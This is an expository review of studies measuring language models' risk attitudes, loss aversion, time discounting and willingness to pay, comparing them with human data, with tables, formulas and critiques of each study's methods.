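Most of the models did avoid risk in a different way, by taking the sure amount when the gamble had the same expected value. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. The exceptions included GPT-4o mini, which took the gamble more than half of the time even when it had the lower expected value.

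Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how a win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. In the human version of this task, people rate equal gains and losses about equally. Eight of the nine assistants rated gains more strongly, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway down. This pattern depended on asking about each outcome separately. When two models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings rose almost in a straight line with the amount of money. One model no longer rated gains more strongly than losses, and the other rated losses slightly more strongly.

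The ratings did not reliably predict the choices better than the sums of money did. An assistant's vivid description of how a loss would feel may therefore have no effect on whether it decides to take the risk. Comparison also seems to work differently in people, who show more loss aversion when weighing a gain against a loss than when rating each separately.

### Preferences, beliefs and older models

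In an NBER paper, Bini and colleagues tested a broader set of errors known from finance, using sixteen questions from the psychology literature. Six questions are about preferences, such as whether to accept a bet that could lose money, and ten are about beliefs, such as whether tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. The researchers put each question 100 times to twelve models that four companies released between 2022 and 2024. They counted an answer as rational if it followed expected utility theory or the laws of probability, and as human-like if it matched the usual human mistake.

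| Human bias in preferences | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing safe with gains but gambling with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Misjudging the weight of probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging one decision in isolation | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
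| Inconsistent patience | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

*Share of answers that matched the usual human mistake.*

The same models were mostly rational on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly most of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight each, and Llama 3 70B on five. All four always answered the question about a run of heads correctly.

The newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to answer a preference question rationally, and 27 points more likely to give the human answer. They were also 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power make its beliefs more accurate, but they did not test either explanation.

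"Human-like" has a narrow meaning here. Twenty of the 24 entries in the table are exactly 0% or 100%, while groups of people give a mixture of answers. The table also covers only six questions. Only one of them tests loss aversion, and the four models disagreed on it.

The trend toward human-like preferences may not have lasted. The 2026 models in Marks and Vollberg's study mostly followed expected value and showed little loss aversion. The older study used different questions, so this is weak evidence of a change. Reasoning may partly explain the difference. The older study's prompts required models to choose first and explain briefly afterward, so they could not reason before choosing. In the study by Tak and colleagues, reasoning before answering pushed models toward expected value.

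### Do models copy people or expect them to be rational?

Models may make human-like errors because they copy patterns in text about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this explanation by changing the text given to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B just before they made a choice.

In the first two experiments, researchers invented a country with two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which always exchange one for one. They told some of the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which would mean that people like Tenits better. They told others that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like having more money. Both versions made the models favor Tenits in their own choices, and by similar amounts. The models followed whichever currency was described as preferred, whether or not the
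 preference showed that people liked that currency better. In the first experiment, 37.5% followed the human preference when doing so didn't reduce the expected payoff, but only 17% did when it halved the payoff.

In a third experiment, models read a description of how people had supposedly answered a series of coin-flip bets. The description showed people as either loss-averse or drawn to risky gains. Qwen's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.74 after the loss-averse description and about 0.93 after the gain-seeking one. GPT-4o's differed in the same direction, at about 1.24 and 1.07. Whether the description covered 43 people or 10,583 made almost no difference, although the larger group is much better evidence of how people behave.

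Finally, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models summaries of real papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.09 without a summary, 1.79 after a summary of the paper that put the human figure at 1.96, and 1.04 after a summary of the one that put it at 1.07. They conclude that models can learn a bias from papers about it, making those papers self-fulfilling prophecies. Yechiam co-wrote the paper reporting 1.07, so he has a stake in the dispute over the human figure.

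That conclusion goes further than this last experiment supports. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the summary, so a model that imitated the people in the paper may just have been following instructions. The third experiment did not have this problem, and neither did a test by Bini and colleagues, who gave models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers to three questions about risk became 29 percentage points less common than when the prompt just told the model to be a rational investor. Following instructions can't easily explain this result, because the models moved toward the errors that the prompt warned them against.

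These tests show that models readily copy behavior they have just read about. But because all of them changed the prompt, they cannot show that models acquired their usual biases by copying text during training. The tenth model in Marks and Vollberg's study offers a little evidence about training. It had learned only from text, with no later training as an assistant, and it also rated gains more strongly than losses. The researchers suggest it may have absorbed the optimism of written language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. They treat this as preliminary because the model's answers came from an earlier round of the study with slightly different prompts.

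Most of the models in these studies neither have a loss-aversion coefficient near 2 nor ask more to sell a mug than they would pay for it. A model that simply reproduced the large literature on loss aversion and the endowment effect should do both, so copying what people do in experiments also cannot fully explain the models' behavior.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They asked models to predict what people would choose in almost 10,000 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles. They then correlated the predictions with the real choices and with the option that had the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means there is no relationship.

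| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, direct answers | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoned answers | 0.94 | 0.61 |

When GPT-4o reasoned first, it predicted that people would nearly always pick the option with the higher expected value. Real people chose that option much less reliably. The model behaved similarly when asked to choose for itself, and its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. Answers given without reasoning first were not especially human either. They were noisy, and an analysis of GPT-4 Turbo's answers of this kind suggests that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

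Reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions both more rational and closer to human choices. Both were possible because people do respond to expected value, though less strictly than GPT-4o predicted. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which matched the human choices better than its predictions for humans did.

People make a similar mistake about one another. In an older experiment, participants saw 47 choices between sets of items and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Taking one candy over two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is available. The participants ranked the choices almost exactly as they would if they assumed the chooser was rational. When GPT-4o reasoned through the same task, its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Liu and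 colleagues think models may have learned how people expect others to behave, partly because editors remove mistakes from much of the published writing that models learn from. This could also explain why a model can seem human in conversation but be a poor guide to what people will do.

The study did not include people's predictions of choices in the same gambles, so it can't show whether GPT-4o overestimates human rationality more than people do. Earlier research found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves, which is the same kind of error. Another limitation is that the models in the study are from 2024.

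The two explanations may apply to different situations. When a prompt contains only amounts and probabilities, a model that reasons can calculate, and it tends to choose the option with the higher average payoff. When the prompt describes what people did, the model can copy that behavior. This would fit the low loss aversion in plain gambles and the higher loss-aversion coefficients after a description of loss-averse people. Simulations of customers or investors could therefore give different results depending on whether the prompt describes human behavior.

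Neither explanation accounts for the reversed prices for mugs and notebooks. Copying people would make a model's selling price higher than its buying price, and assuming that everyone is rational would make the two about equal.

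## Money now or later: time-discounting experiments

People often take a smaller sum today even when waiting would pay far more than a savings account. A model that copies people should do the same, while one that calculates should wait whenever the extra money exceeds the interest the smaller sum could earn in the meantime. Researchers have tested models on such choices since 2023, and their results seem to conflict. Early studies found models less patient than people, while a 2026 study found them several times more patient. Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different estimates of human patience for comparison.

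### Two formulas for impatience

Economists often assume *exponential discounting*, in which a reward loses the same share of its value in each equal period of delay. The earlier formula, *X* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, works this way and is compound interest in reverse. At a discount rate of 200% a year, a dollar received in one year is worth 1 / (1 + 2), or 33 cents, today, and a dollar received in two years is worth 11 cents.

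Psychologists more often use *hyperbolic discounting*:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *V* is the present value of an amount *A* after a delay of *D* days, and a higher *k* means less patience. At *k* = 0.013, $100 in 180 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.013 × 180) = 100 / 3.34, or about $30. At *k* = 0.0016, it is worth 100 / 1.288, or about $78.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value falls quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows, so a person's choice can change as the dates get closer. Someone with *k* = 0.013 will take $100 today over $120 in 30 days, because the $120 is worth $86 to them now. If both payments move back by a year, the $100 is worth $17.41 and the $120 is worth $19.56, so the same person plans to wait. When the year is up, they will change their mind and take the $100. An exponential discounter would stick to the plan, because a 30-day wait reduces value by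 the same proportion whenever it comes.

A daily *k* of 0.013 is higher than a yearly rate of 200%, because over a full year it amounts to 0.013 × 365, or about 475%.

### GPT-4 wants the money sooner

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants paid in tokens. One option was always 1,000 tokens in a month. The other was a larger number of tokens between one and 36 months after that. The researchers set the larger reward by compound interest:

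later reward = 1,000 × (1 + *i*)^(*d*/12)

where *d* is the extra delay in months and *i* is one of seven yearly interest rates, from 5% to 200%. At 5%, one extra month earned four tokens. At 200%, 36 extra months turned 1,000 tokens into 27,000. With nine delays, seven rates and 22 languages, there were 1,386 different questions. GPT-3.5 answered each one 100 times and GPT-4 ten times, with each option listed first half of the time. Neither payment was immediate, so the design leaves out any special attraction of having money today.

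GPT-3.5 chose to wait for the later reward 22% of the time, and it was about as likely to wait at an interest rate of 5% as at 200%. It could distinguish larger rewards from smaller ones, since its choices did respond to the amounts when both rewards came at the same time. Goli and Singh call these preferences *lexicographic* because GPT-3.5 compared the dates first and the amounts second, much as a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. A discount rate can't describe such preferences, because no increase in the later reward makes up for the delay.

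GPT-4 waited more often as the interest rate rose, so the researchers could estimate a discount rate for it. They used a variant of the logit model:

P(sooner) = *V*ₛ^(1/*μ*) / (*V*ₛ^(1/*μ*) + *V*ₗ^(1/*μ*))

*V*ₛ and *V*ₗ are the present values of the sooner and later rewards under exponential discounting, and *μ* measures noise. The model nearly always picks the more valuable option when *μ* is close to zero, and picks at random when *μ* is very large.

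| GPT-4's yearly discount rate | Languages that can leave the future unmarked | Languages that usually mark the future |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 172% to 195% | 195% to 221% |
| Reasoned answers | 121% to 137% | 130% to 147% |

*95% confidence intervals.*

Human studies with similar delays had all found discount rates below 100%. For a closer comparison, Goli and Singh also ran the experiment with real currencies. GPT-4's rate was 119% in English with US dollars, compared with 4% to 30% in human studies from the early 1990s. Its rate was 129% in Danish with kroner, compared with 25% and 28% in two human studies.

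Reasoning narrowed the gap: GPT-4 chose to wait 34.5% of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 16% when it answered directly. Goli and Singh point out that explaining a choice can also change what people choose, so a model's reasoned answers are not strictly comparable with those of people who simply picked an option.

The table's columns come from a theory about how grammar marks the future. A German speaker can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while an English speaker usually needs "will" or "going to". Earlier research found that speakers of languages like German and Mandarin save and plan more. GPT-4 was also slightly more patient in those languages, but the effect is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and people, and the two groups' ranges overlap for reasoned answers. Differences between individual languages were much larger. With direct answers, GPT-4 chose to wait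 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. The ranking of languages also changed a lot between methods, so it is a poor guide to how patient their speakers are.

GPT-4 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often in its written reasons as the delay grew. Its high discount rate may therefore partly reflect doubt that the tokens would arrive, as people's rates can too. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, also link models' risk and time preferences and compare the link to human biases.

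Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used dollars and much longer delays. They had nine models choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, such as $920 now or $1,000 in a month. They asked each of the 217 questions 100 times to find each model's switching point for each delay.

To pass an initial competence check, a model had to value the $1,000 less the longer it was delayed, and prefer some money later to no money now. Six of the nine models failed. Four of those six, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, sometimes chose $0 now over money later. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted the future more steeply than people had in a 1991 experiment with the same design.

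Ross and colleagues call this steep discounting irrational, though they note that economists don't agree on a single rational rate. If rationality means coherence, a very impatient chooser can be rational, and "irrational" better describes the six models that failed the check. The agreement with Goli and Singh is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4.

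### A questionnaire on which models look patient

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a set of 27 questions that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues had used to compare heroin patients with people who did not use drugs. Each question offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum later, such as $20 today or $55 in seven days. A person is indifferent between the two at

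*k* = (larger sum / smaller sum − 1) / delay = (55/20 − 1) / 7 = 0.25

so anyone with a lower *k* should wait. The scorer picks the value of *k* that agrees with the most answers.

| Who answered | *k* | Answers that agree with *k* | Value today of $100 in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% | $18 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 96% | $30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% | $69 |
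| Qwen3-4B with a heroin-user persona | 0.0041 | 85% | $58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% | $78 |
| Qwen3-8B with a heroin-user persona | 0.0025 | 89% | $69 |
| Claude and Gemini (versions unspecified) | 0.0016 | 93% | $78 |

*Direct answers. The last column applies the hyperbolic formula.*

All of the models were much more patient than the people. The ties between models mean little, because the scoring allows only a limited set of values.

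The ordinary persona for the two Qwen models was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The heroin-user persona was a 36-year-old with a high school education, about eight years of heroin use and a place in a treatment program, which matched the average patient in Kirby's study. In both models, *k* was about 1.6 times as high with the heroin-user persona as with the ordinary one, roughly in line with the real patients, whose *k* was about twice that of the comparison group. However, the simulated heroin users were three to five times more patient than real people who did not use drugs.

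The models became less patient when the researchers changed the method. The researchers kept the same models, persona and 27 pairs of immediate sums and delays, and the models still answered directly. But this time they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the exact amount at which each model changed its answer. The median *k* was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, so both were less patient than people, whose figure was 0.013.

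Neither measurement is clearly correct. The search found a switching amount for Qwen3-4B on 26 of the 27 questions, but for Qwen3-8B on only eight. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching amount as extreme impatience. But Qwen3-8B's low score on the original questions means that it usually agreed to wait, so some of its missing amounts may reflect extreme patience. The search also assumes that a model willing to wait for $50 would wait for $60. If the model's answers go back and forth as the amount rises, there are several switching points, and which one the search finds is more or less arbitrary.

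Reasoning made the smaller model less patient. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the search found a switching amount on only ten questions. The model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that the money could be used immediately. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number of questions with a switching amount from eight to twelve.

The persona also had a different effect once the models reasoned. When playing a heroin user, Qwen3-8B chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. In the search, it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. It was apparently imitating an ideal patient from writing about addiction treatment, rather than the patients in the data, who were impatient.

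Sometimes the reasoning did not match the choice. Answering as a heroin user, Qwen3-4B gave almost the same argument for taking $47 today when the later sum was $924 and when it was $925, but it chose "now" in the first case and "later" in the second. Outside this questionnaire, Tak and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested did not respond to delay and premium in the orderly way that discounting predicts.

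### Patience inside the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of such choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the smaller questionnaire model. The model processes text in 36 successive layers. To find out which layers affect the choice, they used *activation patching*. They ran the model on two prompts, copied the internal activity at one layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

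In one pair of prompts, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. The first prompt set no deadline, and the model chose the $500,000. The second added one sentence, which made the goal the greatest benefit within eight months, and the model chose the $20,000. Any difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts therefore came from that sentence.

Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, and especially to part of layer 24. In these layers, the model's activity ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries. The activity split cleanly into "sooner" and "later" only at the markers between the user's message and the reply.

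The researchers could also shift the model's preference by changing its internal activity. They computed the average difference between the model's activity for long-term choices and for immediate ones, then added this difference to the activity while the model was running. At the best setting, the relative odds of a long-term answer rose by a factor of about 3.4 on 20 test prompts. Stronger additions made the model's writing worse.

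The model's detailed internal representation of time did not lead to sensible choices. In another test, the researchers set deadlines of one, two or five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive by the deadline. The model still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost always chose the payment that would arrive by the deadline.

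The order of the options can also make a model look patient or impatient. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when the six-month payment was listed first, but 17% of the time when the ten-year payment was listed first. Its overall rate was 55%, which on its own suggests no strong preference. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment more than 90% of the time in either order.

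### Choosing for a user

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured patience in models acting as assistants. The prompt asked the model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and to explain its decision. The delays were one month, six months, one year and five years. For the one-year delay, the later sum ranged from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. There were 240 offers across the four delays, and each model answered each offer 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half of the time.

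The researchers summarized a model's answers by finding the yearly interest rate that fit them best. A perfectly consistent chooser with a 5% rate, for example, would refuse every offer below 5% and accept every offer above it. The *reliability score* measures how close a model came to this ideal, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
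|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |

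*Yearly interest rates implied by the choices of seven of the 16 models.*

All 16 models had overall discount rates between 3.8% and 11.4%, far below the rates of more than 100% that Goli and Singh found for GPT-4. Claude became more patient between versions, with its rate falling from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, then barely changing in Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, however, was less patient than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rate about twice as high.

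A model might show an unusual discount rate because it is bad at compound interest. To check this, Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply, from 1% to 20%, and made offers just above and just below the correct cutoff. The 15 models that took this test chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score, so its high rate without instructions was not an arithmetic mistake.

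In one of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro took $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need the cash, that the payment might never arrive, and that $5 was not worth the trouble of keeping track of it. That trouble is the same however long the wait, so it raises the yearly rate most over short delays. If the trouble is worth $1, it adds about 12 percentage points to the yearly rate over one month but only one point over a year. This could explain why many models' rates were highest for the one-month delay, but so could hyperbolic discounting.

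The test did not include people, so it cannot show whether the models were more patient than their users would be. A 5% discount rate would suit someone with savings but could be a serious mistake for someone who needs the $100 for rent. Adding a user's name gave the models little information about the user's finances and had little effect on the rates. Across six models and 36 names, the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in rates.

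More direct instructions can shift models' choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices under prompts that emphasized the future and prompts that emphasized the present. They call the difference the *manipulability of time orientation*. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasized the future, but only partly adjusted their choices to different identities and places. An assistant may therefore follow an explicit request for patience but fail to infer how patient a particular user is.

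### Why do the results conflict?

The studies report discount rates in different units. The rates are easier to compare when all are converted to what $100 received in 180 days is worth today.

| Who chose | Value today of $100 in 180 days |
|---|---|
| People, Kirby's heroin patients | $18 |
| People, Kirby's comparison group | $30 |
| GPT-4, direct answers, tokens | $56 to $61 |
| GPT-4, reasoned answers, tokens | $64 to $68 |
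| GPT-4, US dollars | $68 |
| Qwen3, Claude and Gemini, Kirby's questions | $69 to $78 |
| People, studies in US dollars | $88 to $98 |
| People, studies in Danish kroner | $89 to $90 |
| 16 models choosing for a user | $95 to $98 |

*Calculated from the rates that Goli and Singh, Rios-Sialer and colleagues, and Fish and colleagues report. The Qwen3 figures are for the ordinary persona.*

The human figures are further apart than the models'. GPT-4 was less patient than the people in the American and Danish studies but more patient than anyone in Kirby's. The models that took Kirby's questionnaire were more patient than Kirby's participants but less patient than the Danes. Goli and Singh would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had compared GPT-4 with Kirby's participants, as would Rios-Sialer and colleagues if they had compared the questionnaire models with the Danes. The claims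 that models are less patient than people and that they are more patient can both be true, because the teams compared models with different groups of people.

This does not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4's figures are still well below those of the 16 models that chose for a user. Possible reasons for the remaining gap include newer models, different questions, reasoning, and the use of market interest rates.

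The discount rate fell from 11.4% to about 5% between Claude versions. This is good evidence that models can become more patient, because Fish and colleagues gave every version the same questions. But the fall is small compared with the gap between GPT-4's rate of nearly 200% and GPT-4o's 6.7%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so most of the difference appeared before the newest models came out. Either models changed a great deal between mid-2023 and late 2024, or the gap came from differences in the questions. Giving the 2023 version of GPT-4 the questions from *EconEvals* would help settle this, but none of these studies did so.

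The two tests of Qwen3 show that the method alone can determine whether a model is more or less patient than Kirby's participants. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that the order of the options can have a similarly large effect, although most of the studies balanced the order. Goli and Singh asked models to play a survey participant, while Fish and colleagues asked them to choose for a user. The role could affect a model's patience, but none of these studies compared the two roles while holding the other details fixed.

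Payment size is a less likely explanation. People tend to be more patient about larger sums, which psychologists call the *magnitude effect*, and *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports similar sensitivities in models. But Ross and colleagues offered $1,000 and found impatience, while the immediate payments in Kirby's questions are all below $100, so the magnitude effect would have pushed the results in the opposite direction.

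Goli and Singh isolated the effect of reasoning by having GPT-4 answer the same questions with and without it. Reasoning lowered the model's discount rate by roughly a third, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Models also gave patient answers to Kirby's questions without reasoning first, so patience does not require reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, reasoning increased impatience.

A model may treat the choice between money now and more money later as a finance problem, and wait whenever the larger payment beats the return on savings or investments. This is sensible for anyone who can save and borrow freely at the same rate, however impatient they are. Even a patient person should take $100 now if investing it would earn more than waiting. If waiting pays more than the interest rate, an impatient person should choose the later payment and borrow against it to spend now. The answers of a model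 that reasons this way reflect the return it expects on money, and are weak evidence of how patient it is.

GPT-5's choices fit this explanation well. Its rates are close to 5% at every delay, and its reliability score of 0.98 means it switched almost exactly at the cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro's choices fit it poorly, because a market rate would not be 25% for one month and 9% for five years. GPT-5.4's choices in the investment test are also hard to reconcile with a rate near 5%. Waiting for $100,000 in ten years instead of taking $20,000 in six months earns about 18.5% a year, but GPT-5.4 chose the larger payment only 62.5% of the time.

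The competence check in *EconEvals* shows that models can apply an interest rate when told to, but not that they do so on their own, so it cannot settle the question. A better test would state the interest rate on the user's savings account and vary it. If a model compares the offer with the market, the extra money needed for it to choose waiting should increase as the rate rises. Another test would replace the money with something the user cannot invest, such as a shorter or longer period of pain relief, so that only patience could explain the choice.

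## Willingness to pay for goods and their features

A model choosing between money now and more money later can use an interest rate, but there is no similar rule for how much extra a shopper should pay for a faster laptop or a room with a view. Some researchers ask a model to stand in for shoppers so that a company can learn what to charge, and others ask it to shop for a user. Both groups usually use a *choice experiment*, which marketers call *conjoint analysis*. It is a survey in which respondents choose among options whose features and prices the researcher varies.

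### How choices put a price on a feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know what fluoride in toothpaste is worth to people. A choice experiment offers two tubes, perhaps one with fluoride at $2.99 and one without at $1.99, and then repeats the question with other combinations. The researcher fits a logit model in which each tube has a utility:

*U* = *b*(fluoride) × fluoride + *b*(price) × price + terms for the other features

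Here "fluoride" is 1 if the tube contains it and 0 if not. Each *b* is a coefficient that measures how much a feature, or an extra dollar, changes the utility. The price coefficient is normally negative. Willingness to pay for fluoride is the price increase that exactly cancels its benefit:

willingness to pay = *b*(fluoride) / −*b*(price)

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) estimated these coefficients from the answers of an early OpenAI model. The coefficient was 1.647 for fluoride and −0.484 per dollar for price, so the model would pay 1.647 / 0.484 = $3.40 for fluoride. If two tubes are otherwise identical and the one with fluoride costs $1 more, its utility is higher by 1.647 − 0.484 = 1.163, and the logit formula gives a 76% chance that the model picks it. At $3.40 more, the two tubes have equal utility and the model is equally likely to pick either. Above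 that, it is more likely to pick the one without fluoride.

Taking a ratio removes differences in decisiveness. If both coefficients were twice as large, the model would choose the fluoride tube 91% of the time when it cost $1 more, but its willingness to pay would still be $3.40. However, the ratio becomes very large when the price coefficient is close to zero, so a chooser whose choices barely depend on price will seem willing to pay almost anything.

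The estimate can also lie outside the range of prices the researcher offered. The tubes in this experiment cost between $0.99 and $2.99, so their prices never differed by more than $2. The $3.40 estimate depends on the model responding to larger price differences in the same way.

### Models in place of survey respondents

Brand and Ngwe of Microsoft and Israeli of Harvard Business School first compared the early model with a 2020 survey of American shoppers whose results had matched real market outcomes. Respondents would pay $3.27 for fluoride, close to the model's $3.40, and $1.97 to avoid aluminum in deodorant, more than twice the model's $0.91.

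The team then ran five surveys of their own, with about 300 Americans in each, and put matching questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each person made 12 choices between two versions of a toothpaste, laptop or tablet, and said whether they would buy the one they preferred. The model answered as a randomly selected customer. Survey fatigue doesn't affect a model, so the team asked it about every combination of features. They also repeated each question dozens of times.

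Two of the surveys added features that shoppers would not have seen before: pancake and cucumber toothpaste, and a laptop with a built-in projector. For these, the researchers also tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on about 3,600 choices that people had made in the earlier survey of ordinary toothpaste or laptops.

| Feature | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning |
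|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | $2.90 | $9.30 | Close to people |
| Pancake flavor instead of mint | About −$7.00 | Above zero | −$2.40 |
| Built-in projector | About a third of GPT-3.5's figure | $1,074 | Close to people |
| MacBook instead of Microsoft Surface | Above zero | Below zero | Above zero |
| Larger laptop screen | Above zero | Below zero | Below zero |

*Willingness to pay in the two surveys with new features. A negative figure is the discount needed to make up for the feature.*

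Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's estimate of willingness to pay for fluoride in toothpaste was three times the price of the most expensive tube on offer. It also overestimated willingness to pay for pancake flavor. Its estimates for laptop storage and memory were closer, at 64% to 90% of people's.

Fine-tuning on the earlier surveys corrected most of these errors, even for features those surveys did not mention. One likely reason is that every willingness to pay in a survey has the same denominator, the price coefficient. A model that learns how strongly people react to laptop prices should therefore give a better figure for any laptop feature, including a new one. The toothpaste survey also included strawberry and cinnamon, which people liked less than mint, so the model could learn that people will pay less for unusual flavors.

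Neither lesson helps much with a different product. When Brand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on laptops and asked about tablets, its estimates for brand, storage and memory moved further from people's, and its estimate for screen size had the wrong sign. The tablets cost $450 to $650 and the laptops $1,000 to $1,400. The researchers also point out that the two products' features barely overlapped. For example, 8 GB was the most memory a tablet could have and the least a laptop could have.

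Fine-tuning did not make the model any better at reproducing differences between groups of customers. In the first laptop survey, people with household incomes below $50,000 would pay $17.80 for each extra gigabyte of memory, and people with incomes above $150,000 would pay $19.40. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's figures were −$4.40 for the poorer group and $99.60 for the richer one. It also chose no laptop 95% of the time when simulating the poorer customers, compared with 49% for the real ones. After fine-tuning with each person's income and gender, the model's estimates were nearly the same across groups. In the second laptop survey, men needed a $50 discount to take a MacBook over a Surface and women would pay $249 extra, but the fine-tuned model put the premium at $45 for men and $57 for women. This may be partly because dividing 300 people into groups leaves few examples of each.

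Most of these results come from a model several generations old, and a newer one may need less correction. GPT-4o's valuation of the projector was about $333 without fine-tuning, close to the human figure. In October 2025, Brand and colleagues described the models' estimates as realistic and comparable to human ones, but in their April 2026 revision they call the estimates "often inaccurate" and sometimes wrong in sign. They recommend using models to supplement human surveys rather than replace them.

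### Predicting a person and predicting a group

Brand and colleagues gave the model at most a few facts about each customer. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave models far more detail, taken from a survey of 522 Koreans in their thirties that included 65 items on each person's background, education, tastes and knowledge of the arts. For an art exhibition and a concert, each person had said whether they would go at the regular price, whether they would go if they could name their own price, and how much they would then pay. People who can name their own price may offer less than the most they would pay, so this amount may be lower than their willingness to pay. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B each received one person's profile at a time and answered the same questions in Korean.

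The models were poor at predicting individuals' answers. GPT-4o matched 62% of people on whether they would attend the concert at the regular price, while guessing would match about half. It named the exact amount a person would pay for the concert only 5% of the time, though an answer off by a single won counted as wrong. Each model got every answer right for fewer than 5% of the people.

Accuracy improved when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with the person's real ones before asking the next question. Qwen's exact matches on the concert price rose from 10% to 34%. Rewriting the profile as a life story made the predictions worse overall, and asking the models to reason first did not reliably help.

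At the group level, Choi and colleagues tested whether the same traits predicted attendance and payment in the models' answers as in people's. When the models relied on their own earlier answers, 55% to 66% of the traits had an effect in the same direction as in the human data. When the models saw people's real answers, 72% to 86% did. The researchers call the group-level results reasonable, which seems generous for the first condition, because random answers would get the direction right about half the time. In the second, some of the agreement may come from the human answers the models were given. The models' prices also bunched at a few amounts, while people's varied widely, so a company could not use the models' prices to estimate how many customers it would lose by charging more.

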